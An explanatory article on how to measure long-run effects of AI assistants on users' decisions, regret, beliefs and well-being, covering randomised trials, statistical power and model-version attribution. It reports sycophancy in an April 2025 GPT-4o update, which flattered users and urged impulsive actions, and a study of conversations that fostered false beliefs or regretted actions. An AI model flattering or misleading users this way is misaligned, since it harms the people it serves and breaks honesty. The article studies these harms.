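# Measuring the long-run outcomes of AI assistant use: attribution, confounding, attrition and privacy

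## What a long-run effect is and how it is estimated

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers questions and does tasks in conversation. Developers judge these programs mostly by how much people like a reply when they read it. A long-run outcome is something about the user, such as a decision, a belief or their well-being, measured weeks or months after they used the assistant. A long-run effect is the part of that outcome that the assistant caused. The methods for estimating these effects come from medicine, economics and psychology. Most are hard to apply to assistants because the product keeps changing, people use it for all kinds of problems, and the records of use are private.

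A user asks an assistant whether she should leave her job. The answer is warm and well organised, and it leans towards leaving. She gives it a thumbs-up and resigns. Six months later, she is either happier than she was or out of work and regretting her decision. Did the assistant change how things turned out?

Many people ask AI assistants for guidance about their own lives. In 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, sorted 37,657 conversations in which users wanted such guidance, and over three-quarters concerned health, careers, relationships or money. The University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice* reports that these requests made up about 6% of the conversations the company reviewed, and that 26% of the requests were about careers.

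### The missing comparison

Crediting or blaming the assistant requires knowing what the user would have done without that answer, and how her next six months would then have gone. She may already have written the resignation letter, or a friend may have been about to give her the same advice. People also tend to ask for help at a low point, and many recover whatever anyone tells them.

Statisticians define the effect on each person *i* using two quantities. Y_i(1) is her life satisfaction at six months if she consults the assistant, and Y_i(0) is her life satisfaction at six months if she does not. The effect on her is Y_i(1) − Y_i(0). Only one of these outcomes happens, and the other is the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same user with a different assistant or with none. More data about her cannot reveal it. *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (2026) points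 out that randomised trials get around this problem for groups of people but never for a single person.

Comparing people who quit their jobs with people who stayed can give a misleading estimate of the effect of quitting. *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2016) reports an experiment in which people who were stuck on a decision could toss a virtual coin on a website. The site gathered 22,511 usable tosses, including 2,186 on "Should I quit my job?", and Levitt surveyed the users two and six months later. Those who reported an important change in their lives were about one point happier, on a ten-point scale, than those who reported none. But people who made changes were also younger, poorer, less educated and less likely to be married, and they probably differed in ways the surveys didn't cover. Age could be a confounder here, because it could affect both the decision and later happiness. In research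 on AI assistants, a confounder is anything that influences both how a person uses the assistant and the later outcome.

The coin toss is a form of random assignment, which deals with confounders, including the ones nobody thought of. Because chance alone decided who got heads, the heads and tails groups were alike on average before the toss in age, income, mood and everything else. If they later differ by more than chance would produce, the toss caused the difference. Across all the questions, Levitt's comparison of people who made a change with people who did not showed a gain in happiness at two months, but the estimate based on the coin was close to zero. At six months the coin-based estimate was clearly positive, with all of the gain coming from important decisions, so a study that had stopped at two months would have reached a different conclusion. The peer-reviewed version, *Heads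 or Tails* (Levitt, 2021), keeps the six-month finding.

Many people who tossed the coin ignored the result. On important questions, about 56% of respondents did what it indicated, where 50% would mean that it had no influence, so getting heads changed the decision of roughly one person in ten. Comparing everyone who got heads with everyone who got tails, whether or not they followed the coin, gives the intention-to-treat effect, which is the difference between groups as they were assigned. *The role of assignment in defining and identifying causal effects* (2024) writes it as E[Y^(z=1) − Y^(z=0)], where E is an average over people and *z* is the assignment. The comparison includes people who ignored the coin because those who followed it are self-selected, and dropping the rest would reintroduce confounding.

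To get from the effect of the toss to the effect of the decision, Levitt used a simple ratio:

effect of changing = (happiness of heads group − happiness of tails group) ÷ (share of heads group who changed − share of tails group who changed)

For important decisions, he estimated this at about one standard deviation (SD) at six months. The SD is the usual measure of how much scores vary between people. If making a change is worth one SD to people who do so because of the coin toss, and the toss changes the decisions of one person in ten, then the average effect of getting heads is only about 0.1 SD. Advice also changes only some people's decisions, so its average effect is diluted in the same way. The average effect should be even smaller for an assistant that people use mainly for other things, which is why studies of assistants need so many participants.

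The ratio is harder to apply to an assistant. It is valid only if the toss affects happiness solely through the decision, but an assistant can also affect a user's happiness by comforting her or taking up her evenings, whatever she decides about her job. The intention-to-treat effect does not require this assumption, so *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) makes it the primary analysis.

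"Did the assistant help?" could mean help compared with no assistant, with last month's model, or with a talk with a friend, and each comparison has its own answer. The estimand is the exact comparison that a study is designed to estimate: which people, which treatments, which outcome, and at what time. In a guideline quoted in *Estimands in Real-World Evidence Studies* (2023), drug regulators similarly ask how the outcome of a treatment compares with what would have happened to the same subjects under an alternative. Researchers who don't fix the estimand in advance can choose among the possible comparisons after seeing the data.

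### Why immediate ratings dominate

Measuring immediate approval requires none of these methods. A thumbs-up costs the company almost nothing to collect, arrives within seconds, and is tied to a specific question, reply and model. If a user feels regret in the sixth month, the company usually never hears of it, and the regret doesn't come with a record of which question, reply and model it relates to.

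Ratings therefore serve both to train models and to test them. In *Long-term Measurements*, a position paper led from Google, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) complain that current reinforcement learning methods for language models consider only immediate human preferences. Reinforcement learning here means adjusting a model so that it produces more of the replies that score well. Testing relies on the A/B test, in which a company randomly assigns users to the current version of a product or a changed one and compares the two groups. An A/B test is a randomised trial, usually a short one, that measures whatever the company can log.

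OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT‑4o shows what short-term measures can miss. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The users liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched the update because of the positive signals. It finished the rollout on 25 April and began to withdraw the update on 28 April. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward signal in training. The company said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", in a statement reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025).

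OpenAI's account gives no sign that the random assignment failed. The test measured whether people liked the new version, and they did. Random assignment makes a comparison fair, but it doesn't ensure that the test measures the right outcome. The episode is weaker evidence about long-run harm, because the fault was discovered within days and the account includes no later measurements of the users. Ratings still have some value, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, as OpenAI notes. But they are a poor guide to what happened to the user who resigned, because she gave her rating before it happened.

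### Where long-run data can come from

Mitchell and colleagues define longitudinal effects as those that grow, or only appear, as the period of use lengthens. In one of their examples, a user who signals mental health trouble ten times in a single conversation may just be curious, but one who does so over ten weekly sessions may be getting worse, even though the amount of text is about the same. They group the sources of data on these effects into controlled studies, field studies and simulated users, and list the strengths and weaknesses of each.

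| Source of data | Advantages | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled studies | Random assignment isolates the effect of one behaviour, such as flattery; participants fill in validated questionnaires at fixed intervals; researchers choose topics and model settings | Participants drop out; people who know that researchers log their chats behave differently; most studies last only weeks |
| Field studies | Behaviour is natural; the data span many tasks and kinds of user; researchers can follow whole populations over time | No causal claims, because outside events confound the comparison; companies hold most of the data; users may disclose more than they agreed to share |
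| Simulated users | No person comes to harm; studies are easy to scale up; researchers can probe harms that nobody has yet seen | Long simulations drift into unrealistic scenarios; invented personas carry stereotypes; risks absent from the model's training data cannot surface |

In a simulation, a language model plays the user, so a simulated user's "regret" at month six is a prediction that researchers still have to check against real people. Simulations can suggest which long-run harms deserve a trial, but they cannot replace the trial. Field data lack random assignment, and chat logs contain only what users type. Mitchell and colleagues warn that a user's silence about a psychological state does not show that the state is absent. A woman who stops mentioning her low mood may have recovered, or she may have stopped expecting the assistant to help.

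Of the three sources, only controlled studies estimate an effect on real people without assuming away confounders. The examples that Mitchell and colleagues give ran for between three and twelve weeks, with participants using a chatbot on the researchers' schedule. They suggest combining the three sources, but their scheme treats field studies as observational, so it has no obvious place for a randomised trial inside a product that people already use for their own purposes. Such a trial would combine natural behaviour with random assignment, and the companies that own the products are best placed to run it.

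### An invented trial

The following trial and its numbers are invented. An assistant's developer recruits 20,000 consenting users. A computer randomly assigns half of them to version A and half to version B, and they use the assistant as they please. After 26 weeks, everyone answers a questionnaire on life satisfaction, and the researchers compare the average scores of the two groups as assigned. The researchers don't know it, but assignment to B lowers life satisfaction by about 0.05 SD. If their result is correct, the reporting template in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* would have them report that, among these consenting users, assignment to B rather than A changed life satisfaction by an estimated −0.05 SD over 26 weeks, and that any wider claim needs more evidence.

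An effect of 0.05 SD is too small for any user to notice, but it can still matter across a population. On a ten-point scale with an SD of 2 points, it is a tenth of a point. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve and that B shifts the whole curve down by this amount. The share of people more than 1.5 SD below the old average then rises from 6.7% to 7.4%, or about seven more people in every thousand. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and seven in a thousand of them is over three million people. The same difference in averages could also arise if one user in twenty lost a full SD and the rest lost nothing, so comparing averages cannot distinguish the two cases.

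Can 20,000 people reveal so small an effect? Two groups of 10,000 will differ a little by luck even if A and B are identical. In SD units, the typical size of that chance difference (the standard error) is √(2/n), with *n* people in each group, which here gives √(2/10,000) = 0.014. By the usual convention a result counts as a detection if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For a real effect to clear that bar in 80% of trials, which is what "80% power" means, its true size must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. The two add up to 2.8, so:

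smallest detectable effect = 2.8 × √(2/10,000) ≈ 0.04 SD

The true effect is a harm of 0.05 SD, so the trial looks just large enough, with about a 94% chance of detecting it. With 500 people per group, the smallest detectable effect would be 0.18 SD, and the trial would almost certainly miss the harm.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls for a stricter threshold than the convention for new claims about AI: p < 0.005, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a difference in fewer than 1 in 200 trials. This raises the multiplier from 2.8 to about 3.65 and the smallest detectable effect to 0.052 SD, so the trial falls just short. The guidelines allow a looser threshold for pre-registered trials with more than 1,000 people per group, and this trial would meet it if the researchers had published their plan in advance.

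Even so, the margin is thin, and each practical difficulty reduces it. Life satisfaction may be the wrong outcome to measure. If B mostly distorts beliefs or leads people into decisions they regret, the questionnaire will detect only part of the harm. If the company moves both groups to a common new version at week 13, users get half the intended exposure. If the effect grows steadily with exposure, it then shrinks to 0.025 SD, which is too small to detect reliably. Random assignment prevents confounding in the comparison between A and B, but not in a comparison between heavy and light users of B, because people choose how much they use it. Attrition, the loss of participants before follow-up, is another problem. Levitt received 13,935 completed surveys at two months and 8,159 at six. If the invented trial loses 40% of each group at random, the smallest detectable effect rises to 0.051 SD.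 If the unhappiest users of B leave first, B could look harmless however many people remain. Privacy limits who agrees to join and how long the company may keep the records that link users' versions to their answers in week 26. Any random noise the company adds to the published results to protect individuals has to be small compared with a difference of 0.05 SD.

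## Choosing the outcome: decision quality, regret, belief accuracy and well-being

The invented trial uses a life-satisfaction questionnaire, but its researchers could have checked whether the woman who resigned decided sensibly, whether she regrets it, whether her beliefs about her prospects were true, or whether her life is going well. The same person can do well on some of these outcomes and badly on others. She might have reasoned carefully and understood exactly what happened when her new firm closed and she lost her job, but still be miserable.

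### Decision quality

Decision quality is how well a person chose, given what she knew and wanted at the time. It concerns the process of deciding rather than the result, which also depends on luck.

Suppose that before resigning, the woman had six months of savings and a written offer from another firm. She researched the firm and estimated a 90% chance that it would survive the year, which was about right. If it survives, moving raises her life satisfaction by 1 point on a ten-point scale, and if it fails, moving lowers it by 2 points. The expected gain is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 points. She moves, and the firm closes in the fourth month. Her decision was still a good one given what she knew. If 1,000 people made this choice about 1,000 such firms, around 100 would end up worse off. A developer that judged its assistant's career advice by complaints would hear mostly from those 100.

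People find it hard to ignore how a decision turned out when they judge how well it was made, a tendency psychologists call outcome bias. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, ran five experiments in which students read about medical decisions or monetary gambles and their outcomes. The students rated the quality of the thinking, the competence of the decision maker, or their willingness to let that person decide for them. They understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had, so the outcome was no evidence of how good the choice was. They still gave higher ratings when the outcome was good.

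The first of those experiments had only 20 participants, and each judged the same decisions with good and bad endings. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated it in a preregistered online study with 692 people. The bias appeared again, even though each participant saw only one kind of ending and so couldn't compare the two versions and infer that the ending was supposed to matter.

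Outside the laboratory, a bad result is sometimes evidence of a bad decision, because an observer rarely knows everything the person knew. If someone's new employer collapses within a month, she may have ignored warning signs. But a rater who reads a chat log and then learns that the user lost her job will probably blame the assistant's advice more than the log justifies.

To keep the outcome from influencing the rating, researchers usually have raters judge a record made at the time of the decision, without telling them what happened next. Raters can check whether the person knew the main facts, considered an alternative and chose something that fit her stated goals. Medical researchers similarly test what a patient knows about her options and compare the treatment she chose with her stated goals.

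The most convenient record of how a user reached a decision is her conversation with the AI assistant, but the assistant wrote half of it. If the assistant answers every career question with a list of pros and cons, the transcript will look like careful deliberation even if the user had already made up her mind and skimmed the list. A better test is to ask her, away from the assistant and before she acts, what her alternatives are and what could go wrong.

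Results are more useful when researchers compare large randomised groups, because luck evens out between them. Average results can also reveal errors that a rating of the decision process would miss. Tossing a coin would rate very poorly as a way to decide, yet the people in Levitt's experiment who made an important change because of the coin were happier six months later. Their own deliberation had apparently been making them too cautious. A process rating is suitable for judging a single reply, but comparing two versions of an assistant requires measuring results as well.

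### Regret

Regret is the wish to have chosen differently. In medicine, researchers often measure it with the Decision Regret Scale. People rate five statements about a decision on a five-point scale from strong agreement to strong disagreement: that it was right, that they regret it, that they would make it again, that it did them a lot of harm and that it was wise. Researchers convert each answer to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100, with higher numbers for more regret, and take the average.

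The regret scale is short, works for almost any decision, and lets people apply their own standards. But regretting a choice means believing that another would have gone better, so a regret score depends on the user's guess about an outcome that neither she nor the researchers can observe.

Her guess about the alternative can lead her to regret a decision that was right. After her new employer closes, the woman misses her old salary and scores 75 for regret. She doesn't know that her old department shut a month before the new firm did, and that she would have lost that job too. Her regret is worth knowing about as a form of distress, but it would be a mistake to count it as evidence that the assistant's advice harmed her.

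A person may also feel no regret because she never recognises the error. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports apparent examples from 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. The researchers, some of them at Anthropic, were studying disempowerment, which they define as the extent to which a conversation gives a user inaccurate beliefs about reality, leads her to value judgements that are not authentically hers, or moves her to act against her own values. They chose these three criteria because each can lead to actions that the user later regrets. A transcript rarely shows what a user truly values, so most of their ratings concern the potential for disempowerment rather than whether it happened.

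One language model screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model rated the potential for harm in the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". If the rating was moderate or severe, the model also checked for signs that the harm had occurred, such as an expression of regret or an action based on a false belief. The researchers then used software to group similar conversations and summarize them without identifying details. More than 95% of the stronger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, which is a lenient test on a scale with only four levels.

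Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Signs that users had actually adopted distorted beliefs appeared in 0.048%, or roughly 720 conversations, and signs that they had acted against their values appeared in 0.018%, or roughly 270. In a group of about 50 of those 270, users had sent messages that the assistant had drafted or coached them to write, mostly to romantic interests, former partners and relatives. Many regretted it immediately, and the summaries include the phrase "I should have listened to my own intuition".

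In another group of about 50 cases, users had come to hold distorted beliefs, such as that they were under coordinated surveillance or had uncovered a vast fraud conspiracy. Some had ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or lost money because of these beliefs. Most expressed continued belief rather than regret. A regret questionnaire would have identified the people who regretted the messages they sent, but missed most of those who believed they were under surveillance, whose losses look at least as serious.

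Thumbs-up ratings also fail to detect false beliefs. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, Sharma and colleagues found that those with signs of an adopted false belief received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. Conversations with signs of a regretted action received a much lower share.

The researchers examined each conversation on its own and could see only what users typed to the assistant. If a woman regrets her resignation six months later and tells her sister, her regret does not appear in their data. For this reason, they think their rates of actual harm are probably a lower bound, although they also report that their classifiers make mistakes, and some of these may be false alarms. The method is also more likely to detect regret that comes quickly. A hurtful text message can backfire while the conversation is still open, but a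 career change usually takes longer. The figure of 0.018% is therefore very weak evidence of how often people come to regret large decisions.

Regret is also hard to compare in a randomised trial, because researchers can only ask about a decision that someone made. Suppose 400 users of version A leave their jobs and 600 users of version B do. If the researchers compare regret only among the leavers, they are no longer comparing the randomised groups. The extra 200 leavers under B may have had weaker reasons to go, or may be more prone to second thoughts. Researchers can avoid this by asking all 20,000 users about the most important choice they faced in the past six months, including a choice to keep things as they were.

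### Belief accuracy

Beliefs can be checked without asking how anyone feels about them, which makes accuracy a natural outcome for the users who never regret anything. Belief accuracy is the match between how confident a person is in a set of claims and whether those claims are true. The standard measure is the Brier score. For a single claim it is

Brier score = (p − o)²

where *p* is the probability that the person gives to the claim, and *o* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. Someone who is 90% confident in a false claim scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. Someone who is 60% confident in it scores 0.36. Answering 50% to everything always gives 0.25, so both of them would have done better by admitting that they had no idea.

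Squaring the error gives people a reason to report their true confidence. Suppose someone thinks a claim has probability *q* but reports *p*. Her expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², where lower is better. Its slope with respect to *p* is 2(p − q), which is zero only when p = q, so she can expect a worse score if she overstates or understates her confidence.

Counting correct answers doesn't show whether a user's confidence is justified. For example, before using an assistant, a user might answer 60% of questions correctly and be 60% sure of each answer. Her average Brier score is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. After a month with a very confident assistant, she answers 70% correctly but is 95% sure of every answer. Her score is now 0.7 × 0.0025 + 0.3 × 0.9025 ≈ 0.27, which is worse because she is almost certain of her wrong answers.

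A Brier score needs a ground truth, an agreed answer to compare the belief with. Researchers have one for last year's unemployment rate, but not for "my manager is trying to push me out", unless the manager reveals their intentions, or for "I would be happier if I had stayed", which nobody can ever observe. This seriously limits the use of Brier scores in studying personal advice. When Sharma and colleagues sorted potential distortions of belief by subject, the most common subject was what somebody else was thinking or feeling.

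An average can also hide the one belief that matters. Suppose a trial tests 16 claims. A user's confidence in the 15 true ones rises from 60% to 80%, which cuts her error score on each from 0.16 to 0.04. Her confidence in the last, the false claim that her colleagues are plotting against her, rises from 60% to 95%. Her average error score still falls from 0.17 to 0.09, so the assistant appears to have made her beliefs more accurate, even though she is now preparing to confront her colleagues about a plot that doesn't exist.

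Most evidence on assistants and beliefs comes from politics, where beliefs are easier to check against facts. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,499 people for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* reports that 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible UK voters, said they had asked a chatbot for information relevant to their vote around the 2024 general election.

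The team then ran randomised trials with 2,858 UK participants in total. Participants first rated their agreement with 16 statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Eight were true statements taken from reports by think tanks of varying political orientation, and eight were false. Participants then researched two of the four topics, using either a chatbot or a search engine, and rated the statements again. Agreement with true statements rose and agreement with false ones fell, especially on the topics participants had researched. The changes were about the same size for chatbots and search. The researchers also found no loss of knowledge in separate comparisons where they instructed GPT‑4o to be persuasive or to support whatever the user already believed.

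Because each participant did not look into two of the topics, the trials can separate what people learned from the effect of answering the same questions twice. Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, included a group with no outside help in two American experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety. People with ChatGPT learned more than that group and about as much as people using Google. People can therefore learn from a chatbot even when they learn no more than they would from search.

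The British participants rated statements on a seven-point scale from "disagree" to "agree", which does not measure how probable they thought each statement was. A person who marks 6 may be 85% sure that a statement is true, or quite certain that it is true but a little overstated. The trials therefore cannot yield a Brier score or show whether people became overconfident. Ash, Galletta and Opocher measured accuracy and confidence separately. They gave some California voters a chatbot called BallotBot, which could draw on the official guide to the November 2024 ballot measures, and gave others a traditional digital voter guide. Voters with BallotBot answered in-depth questions better and were less overconfident. Because BallotBot worked from a vetted document, the result may not apply to a general assistant that answers from what it learned in training.

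The British trials also measured beliefs right after a short session. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, a plain-language account of the work, leaves long-term effects to future research. People may forget a chatbot's answer faster or more slowly than something they found themselves. A later quiz on the same 16 statements would have tested this, but it would have required finding the participants again.

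### Well-being

Accurate beliefs and sound decisions matter to most people partly because they help life go better. Well-being is how well a person's life is going for her, and researchers nearly always measure it by asking her. The Satisfaction With Life Scale has five statements about one's life as a whole, each rated from 1 to 7, for a total between 5 and 35. The UCLA Loneliness Scale has 20 questions about how often a person feels, for example, left out or in tune with others, each rated from 1 to 4, for a total between 20 and 80. Mitchell and colleagues point AI researchers to both scales, but they regard a model's estimates of a person's score from what she types as weak approximations that depend on the context.

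These scales have the advantage of covering everything at once. If an assistant improves someone's career and ruins her sleep, her rating of her life as a whole should reflect the net effect. But that rating also reflects everything else in her life, which is one reason the effects of an assistant are so small relative to the spread of scores.

Feelings tend to drift back towards their earlier level after a change, which is called adaptation. A user may be miserable for two months after resigning and close to normal by the sixth month, so a single questionnaire in week 26 would record almost none of that distress. A trial that measures well-being every four weeks and adds up the scores would include it.

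The standards people use to rate themselves can also shift while their feelings or circumstances stay the same. Suppose a user sees two friends every week in January and scores 50 on the loneliness scale. By June she sees one friend a month, spends most evenings talking to the assistant and scores 45. She may feel less lonely, or she may have stopped expecting much from other people, so that "often left out" now describes a worse week than it used to. Researchers can't tell which from the score alone, and someone worried about dependence on chatbots would consider the first a benefit and the second a harm.

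Random assignment removes the ordinary kind of shift, but not a shift that the assistant causes, because that shift is part of the difference between the groups. Researchers can guard against this by also asking for counts, such as how many meals a person shared with someone in the past week.

### A trial of personal advice

One large experiment measured well-being weeks after people took advice from an assistant. For *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, recruited 2,302 UK adults, broadly representative of the population, in July 2025. Each participant was randomly assigned to one of nine conditions and talked to GPT‑4o for 20 minutes. In eight conditions, participants discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. These eight covered every combination of three choices about the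 model's instructions: whether to stress safety, whether to give concrete and actionable advice, and whether to include personal information about the participant. In the ninth, the control, participants discussed their hobbies and interests.

A second model checked every reply before participants saw it and had GPT‑4o rewrite anything that looked harmful. After the study, the researchers judged that 0.09% of GPT‑4o's messages were potentially harmful and that, without the filter, 22 participants would have seen at least one.

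Participants answered ten well-being questionnaires before the conversation, straight after it and two to three weeks later, when about 95% of them returned. Topics included depression, anxiety, physical symptoms, sleep, mood, social life and feelings about work. The researchers combined the questionnaires into a single score and measured each person's change from their starting point.

| Measure | Personal advice compared with hobby chat |
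|---|---|
| Reported following the advice | 75.6% against 59.5% |
| Change in well-being straight after the conversation | lower by 0.09 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.15 lower) |
| Change in well-being after 2–3 weeks | lower by 0.02 (95% interval 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher) |
| Rating of whether the advice they followed made them feel better | no clear difference |

People who discussed their problems felt slightly worse than the hobby group when the conversation ended, but the gap had nearly disappeared by follow-up. Giving the model personal information raised the share of people who reported following the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. People whose model had this information also scored 0.05 higher on well-being at follow-up than those whose model lacked it, but they did no better than the hobby group.

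The figure of about 75% is weaker evidence of influence than it seems. Participants reported it themselves, and some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Someone already planning to call her doctor could truthfully say that she followed advice to do so. Even in the hobby group, nearly 60% reported following advice that came up in passing. The random assignment supports only the gap of 16 percentage points, and that gap compares advice on different subjects.

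In both groups, people who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, but Luettgau and colleagues point out that readiness to change could be a confounder. The association was at least as strong among people who had received advice about hobbies.

The team also looked for harm to individuals, which an average could hide. On short questionnaires for depression and anxiety, around 6 to 8% of participants in each condition got clearly worse or moved into the range that suggests a clinical problem. The rates were similar in every condition, including the one where people talked about their hobbies, but they would have looked alarming in a study without a control group.

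Comparison with the hobby group should isolate the effect of being assigned to talk with an advice-giving model about a personal problem instead of a hobby. Both groups talked to the same model for the same time and knew they were in a study, so any benefit from the pleasure of chatting with something attentive should cancel out. The trial found no sign of a difference due to the assigned topic at two to three weeks.

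The comparison cannot show whether talking to GPT‑4o is better or worse than not talking to it. If both kinds of conversation had raised or lowered well-being by the same amount, the difference between them would still have been near zero. The researchers report that scores returned to roughly their starting level, but without a group that had no conversation, there is no way to know where scores would have been by late July without the conversations. The comparison also cannot show how a chatbot's advice compares with a friend's, which would require another group.

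*What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026), a paper on political experiments with chatbots, makes the general point that random assignment identifies the effect of being placed in a condition, but that identifying the effect of what was said requires extra assumptions.

*What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* gives the example of a 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll, both assigned to an uncivil chatbot. They will have very different conversations because each person helps shape their own. In the advice trial, one person in the career condition may have discussed an impending job loss and another a dull commute, so the result is an average over whatever people chose to bring up.

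The trial is also too small to rule out a harm like the one in the invented trial. The researchers assigned people evenly to nine conditions, so only about 250 were in the hobby group. If the merged score has an SD of about one, as such scores usually do, the interval at follow-up runs from −0.07 to +0.04 SD, which includes the invented harm of −0.05. The finding is good evidence against a large lasting effect of one filtered conversation on a typical adult. It provides little evidence about months of daily use, or about people in crisis, whom the researchers deliberately did not seek out.

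### When the user's values change

All of these measures become harder to interpret if the user's goals change between the start and the end. Mitchell and colleagues note that people's goals can change considerably over months, and that existing methods of training and testing models assume that goals stay the same.

Suppose the woman who resigned used to care mostly about income. In January she would have given it a weight of 0.7 and free time a weight of 0.3. Over six months of conversations with the assistant, these weights swap. Meanwhile her satisfaction with her income falls from 7 to 4, and her satisfaction with her free time rises from 4 to 8.

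| Standard | January | July | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her January weights | 6.1 | 5.2 | −0.9 |
| Her July weights | 4.9 | 6.8 | +1.9 |

The facts of her life are the same in both rows, and only the standard differs. Did the assistant do her good?

One answer is that the earlier self should decide, because she asked for help and her goals are the only ones the assistant had no part in shaping. If researchers always defer to the later self, a model could score perfectly by persuading users to approve of wherever they ended up. The objection is that this answer treats all growth as damage. Many parents care about things they would have found dull before they had children, and few think their younger selves should have the final say.

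The later self has an advantage because she has experienced the free time that she could only guess about in January. But she may also have adapted to a loss, or adopted the assistant's view of it. The users in the disempowerment study who believed in conspiracies were also judging after the fact, and most of them were content with their conclusions.

An outside judge, such as a doctor or a financial adviser, can notice debts or delusions that neither self would report. This works best where almost everyone agrees on what counts as harm, and badly for a choice between money and time, where the judge would be substituting one set of preferences for another. Sharma and colleagues reject a fixed list of good values for a similar reason. They hold that people have to discover their own values, and that an assistant that replaces their judgement with its own risks disempowering them, even if it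 is meant to help. They use authenticity as their standard, but concede that transcripts usually don't show whether a value is authentic.

Researchers can make some progress without settling the philosophical question by recording everyone's values at the start and end of a trial. They can then see whether version B moves those values in a particular direction compared with version A. Ordinary growing up would not explain such a difference, though whether the change is welcome remains open. The researchers can also report well-being by both the earlier and the later values. Where the two results disagree, as they do for this woman, averaging them would hide the change in her values, which matters most in her case.

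### The cost of measuring everything

Since each outcome misses something, it is tempting to measure all of them. But every extra test is another opportunity for chance to produce a result. With the usual threshold, a test of an effect that doesn't exist comes out positive 5% of the time. For *k* independent tests, the probability of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95^k

which is 19% for four outcomes, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. Outcomes from the same person usually move together, which makes the true figures somewhat lower.

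The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With four outcomes, each has to reach p < 0.0125. In the invented trial, this raises the smallest detectable effect from 0.040 to 0.047 SD, still just below the true harm of 0.05. If the researchers also test each outcome in ten kinds of user, they have 40 tests. The smallest detectable effect would then be 0.058 SD even if every test could use all 20,000 people, and far larger with a tenth of the people in each test.

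Merging the outcomes into one score, as the advice trial did with its ten questionnaires, avoids most of this problem. This works well for an effect that slightly changes every part of a person's life, but it dilutes an effect on only one. Suppose version B worsens loneliness by 0.05 SD and leaves nine other measures unchanged. If the ten measures correlate at about 0.4 and count equally, the effect on the merged score is only about 0.007 SD, which a trial of 20,000 people could not reliably detect.

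Luettgau and colleagues argue that their Bayesian model is less prone to false positives and needs no correction for multiple comparisons. Such models can provide this protection to the extent that their starting assumptions pull small estimates towards zero. But the interval for the effect of personal information on following advice barely excludes zero, running from 0.002 to 0.08, and this was one of several effects the researchers examined. The finding needs to be replicated before anyone builds on it.

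In the invented trial, the researchers would do better to name one primary outcome in advance and test it at the full threshold. Life satisfaction is a defensible choice because it is the only one of the four outcomes that applies to every user, whether or not they made a decision or formed a belief. The researchers could test regret, belief accuracy and decision quality as secondary outcomes under the stricter threshold, and publish all the results, including null ones.

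## Attributing an effect to a model version

Suppose the invented trial finds that users assigned to version B are less satisfied with their lives after 26 weeks. The developer will want to know what to change, but knowing that these users had version B helps little if B changed during the trial. A drug company can make every tablet in a trial to the same recipe, whereas an AI assistant has several layers that different people change at different times.

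### The layers of an assistant

| Layer | What it does | Who changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it responds to text | The company, when it trains or updates a model |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message | The company, though users can often add instructions of their own |
| Routing | Decides which of several models answers a message | The company writes the rules; the user's choice of model and the topic of her message can affect the result |
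| Memory | Supplies the model with facts and past conversations about this user | The user's own history, and her settings |
| Tools | Let the model search the web, read files or run other programs | The company offers them; the user turns them on |

The term "model version" covers all of these layers as one user encounters them on a given day. Two people can therefore use the same weights and still get different treatments. In the UK advice trial, for example, everyone talked to GPT‑4o, but the researchers gave the model personal information about only some participants.

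Routing can make even users' own reports of which model they used unreliable. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, reports that the head of ChatGPT confirmed in September 2025 that the system might switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. A woman who selected GPT‑4o to talk about her resignation may have read some replies from a different model, but she would still tell researchers that she used GPT‑4o.

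Some systems also change without anyone editing them. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of experts from online platforms and universities, gives the example of a contextual bandit. This is an algorithm that learns from users' responses which option to show to whom. If the users of versions A and B share one algorithm during a trial, the behaviour of B's users alters what A's users see. Giving each group its own algorithm prevents this, but each algorithm then learns from different data than it would after launch, so the trial tests a slightly different product.

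### When a treatment has several versions

Y_i(1), a person's outcome if she consults the assistant, has a definite value only if there is one way of consulting it or if all the ways lead to the same outcome for her. Statisticians call this the assumption of no multiple versions of treatment.

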